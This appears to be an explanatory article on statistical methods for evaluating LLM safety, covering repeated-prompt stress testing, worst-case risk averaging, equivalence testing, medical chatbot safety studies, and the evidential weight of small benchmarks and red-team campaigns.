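A benchmark that runs each prompt once can miss occasional failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes repeating each prompt many times, much as engineers stress-test electronic parts. The method, APST, estimates the failure rate per reply and multiplies it by the expected number of queries to estimate the total number of failures.

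Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. With three replies per prompt at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 replies per prompt at the same temperature, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

The three-reply and 100-reply tests probably differed in something besides the number of replies. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid the difference between the models, but more replies make an estimated failure rate more precise without raising it on average. Under the paper's scoring rules, the labels from the 100-reply test imply average scores of about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, both at least four standard errors below the scores from the three-reply test.

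The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Counted as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful replies and missing refusals | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| All of these and incoherent replies | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

A "missing refusal" is a reply that doesn't explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if it gives no harmful help. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous. Gemma is worse than GPT-OSS under all three definitions.

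Repeats are most useful for finding prompts that sometimes fail. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 94% chance of passing three times in a row, but only a 13% chance of passing 100 times in a row. As expected, the share of prompts with no observed failures in Broadwater's tests was lower for every model with more repeats.

A majority verdict hides rare failures. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict of 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts, and three replies matched it for 95%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three replies per prompt. That is reasonable for finding a model's usual behaviour, but a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 20 tries still counts as safe by majority verdict, and three replies would miss the harmful answer 86% of the time.

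Running the same prompts many times can't replace testing a variety of prompts. Broadwater's 9,000 replies per model measure behaviour on 90 prompts precisely, but they leave any dangerous request outside that set untested.

### Averaging only the worst results

Another way to keep severe failures from disappearing in an average is to average only the worst results. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts this way. Three AI judges scored every reply for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. For each reply, SHARP turns the four harm scores, h₁ to h₄, into one risk score:

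risk = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

A harm score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the risk and a score of 0.9 adds 2.30, so severe harm on one dimension counts heavily. The main result for a model is its average risk on the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 of the 901), which financial analysts call conditional value at risk.

Suppose one model has a risk of 0.1 on each of 100 prompts, while another has a risk of 2 on five prompts and zero on the rest. Both average 0.1 over all the prompts, but over their worst five, the first model averages 0.1 and the second averages 2.

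The published results show much smaller differences than the abstract, which says that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst results. The closest match in the main table is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with average risks of 0.449 and 0.463. Their worst-5% scores are 3.78 and 3.50, a difference of 8%. Of the 55 pairs of models, only this one changes order between the two rankings.

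A buyer can still use the measure to reject any model whose worst results exceed a chosen limit. Five of the 11 models would pass a limit of 4. Abhishek and colleagues recommend grouping models into risk tiers, because resampling the prompts clearly separated only 80% of the model pairs.

SHARP used one reply per prompt, so a high score could come from a persistent weakness or one unlucky reply. SHARP also needs a large set of prompts, because the worst 5% of a small set contains very few conversations. In ChildSafe, the worst 5% of 75 conversations would be about four.

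### How to test for equal safety

Small samples also produce many comparisons with no significant difference, which readers often take as evidence that the models are equally safe. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the models differ by an amount that matters. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
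2. Test whether the data rule out that model A is safer by m or more.
3. Test whether the data rule out that model B is safer by m or more.
4. Call the models equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 0.05 level.

Two models count as equivalent within a margin m if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies entirely between −m and +m. For GPT-5 and Claude in ChildSafe, the unpaired interval runs from −0.005 to 0.035, so they are equivalent with a margin of 0.04 but not 0.03. With the smaller margin, the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

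A tester who picks the margin after seeing this interval can always make it wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore calls margins calculated from the data "exclusion bounds". These bounds show which differences the data rule out, but not whether the remaining ones are small enough to ignore. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale by comparing it with the spread of scores and the usual disagreement between human raters. For a safety test, the margin should also reflect how much extra harm is acceptable.

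A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. In the scaffolding study, Gringras set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance. With about 15,000 replies per condition, the overall drops under ReAct and the critic scaffold were both significant but within the margin. Only four of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks showed equivalence, so the overall result doesn't guarantee that a scaffold is harmless on any particular benchmark.

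#### How many tests equivalence takes

If the true difference is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about this many observations per model:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × Var(difference)/m²

In an unpaired test of GPT-5 and Claude, showing that their scores differ by less than 0.02 would take about 280 conversations per model, and showing that they differ by less than 0.01 would take about 1,110. If both models fail in 1% of conversations, showing that their failure rates differ by less than half a percentage point would take almost 7,000 per model.

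*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies equivalence testing to models that have been compressed to make them cheaper to run. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh's tables list a typical requirement of 1,855 test items for a margin of 2 percentage points and 80% power. But Singh's formula uses 0.842 where the formula above uses 1.282, so each one-sided test has an 80% chance of success and both together have only a 60% chance. The corrected requirement is about 2,570 items.

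Equal scores can also come from different failures. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but differed on 17.7% of the answers. Two models with the same safety score could likewise put different users at risk.

### Equal averages in two medical studies

In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases, three times each. Two physicians scored each reply's diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5. A reply counted as catastrophic if any of these scores was 2 or less, for example because the recommended treatment could kill the patient.

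Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had the highest average totals, 13.89 and 13.80 out of 15. They were equivalent within the planned margin of 1.5 points, with a 90% interval for the difference of −0.47 to 0.30. They also had the fewest catastrophic replies, five out of 324 (1.5%), compared with 39 out of 648 (6.0%) for the other four models (p < 0.001). That p-value is probably too small, because the test treats repeated answers to a case as independent. The grouping also matches the results, which makes a low p-value more likely. A test across all six models, which doesn't depend on the grouping, gave p = 0.009.

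GPT-5.1 is a clearer example of why equivalent averages are not enough to show that models are equally safe. An exploratory test found its average equivalent to those of the top two models, but 12 of its 162 replies were catastrophic, compared with two for DeepSeek R1 and three for Gemini. An exact test comparing GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek R1 gives p of about 0.011. The difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs of models, but it is a good reason to test further before treating the two as interchangeable.

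Liu and colleagues also conclude that Gemini and DeepSeek R1 make different kinds of error despite their equivalent averages. The evidence for this is weak:

| Kind of error | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a rare disease | 4 of 66 | 6 of 66 |
| Being misled by the first findings | 7 of 72 | 5 of 72 |
| Missing harm caused by treatment | 2 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

Differences of two failures could easily be due to chance, with exact p-values above 0.7. The models might have different weaknesses, but this sample can't show it.

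Most dangerous behaviour was intermittent. Of the 34 combinations of case and model with any catastrophic reply, 31 also had at least one reply that was not catastrophic. In one case, a tear in the aorta looked like an ordinary stroke. Gemini and DeepSeek R1 each reasoned correctly in two rounds but recommended potentially fatal anti-clotting drugs in the other. Three rounds are also too few to justify the study's description of a model as "consistently safe" on a case. By the zero-failure formula, three clean replies are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

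*Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling* (Fei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on 35 questions about thyroid eye disease, an autoimmune condition that can threaten sight. Safety ratings did not differ significantly between the chatbots (p = 0.905), but the number of answers rated 3 or lower out of 5 ranged from two for Gemini 3 Pro to seven each for ChatGPT-5.2 and Doubao. If the answers are treated as separate samples, an approximate 95% interval for ChatGPT's rate of these low ratings minus Gemini's runs from −2 to +31 percentage points, so the data are compatible with equal rates but also with a very large difference.

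The test was also poorly suited to finding rare problems. All five chatbots had a median safety rating of 4, and most of their answers scored exactly 4. The test compares how the chatbots rank on each question, so it has little information to use when most ratings are tied. Fei and colleagues warn against reading the result as "absolute safety or equivalence". They recommend repeated sampling, longer conversations and more detailed measures of safety.

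### What a small benchmark can do well

Small benchmarks are good at exposing frequent failures. If a model fails in 5% of conversations, a test of 75 conversations has a 98% chance of including at least one failure. A developer can then fix the problem without knowing whether the true rate is 4% or 8%. A single confirmed failure also disproves a claim that a model never behaves in a certain way.

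Samples of 75 conversations per model can also detect large differences. If one model fails 2 of 75 and another fails 15 of 75, the exact p-value is about 0.001. In ChildSafe, GPT-5 scores 0.89 on content appropriateness and Gemini scores 0.56, a difference of about seven standard errors. Sampling error can't plausibly explain this gap, although a biased judge could.

A few skilled attacks can provide more evidence about a model's safety than thousands of fixed prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an invented example in which an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Testers must first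 measure how often the campaign succeeds against models known to be safe or unsafe, and they must count a campaign of 100 linked attempts as one trial because each attempt builds on the last.
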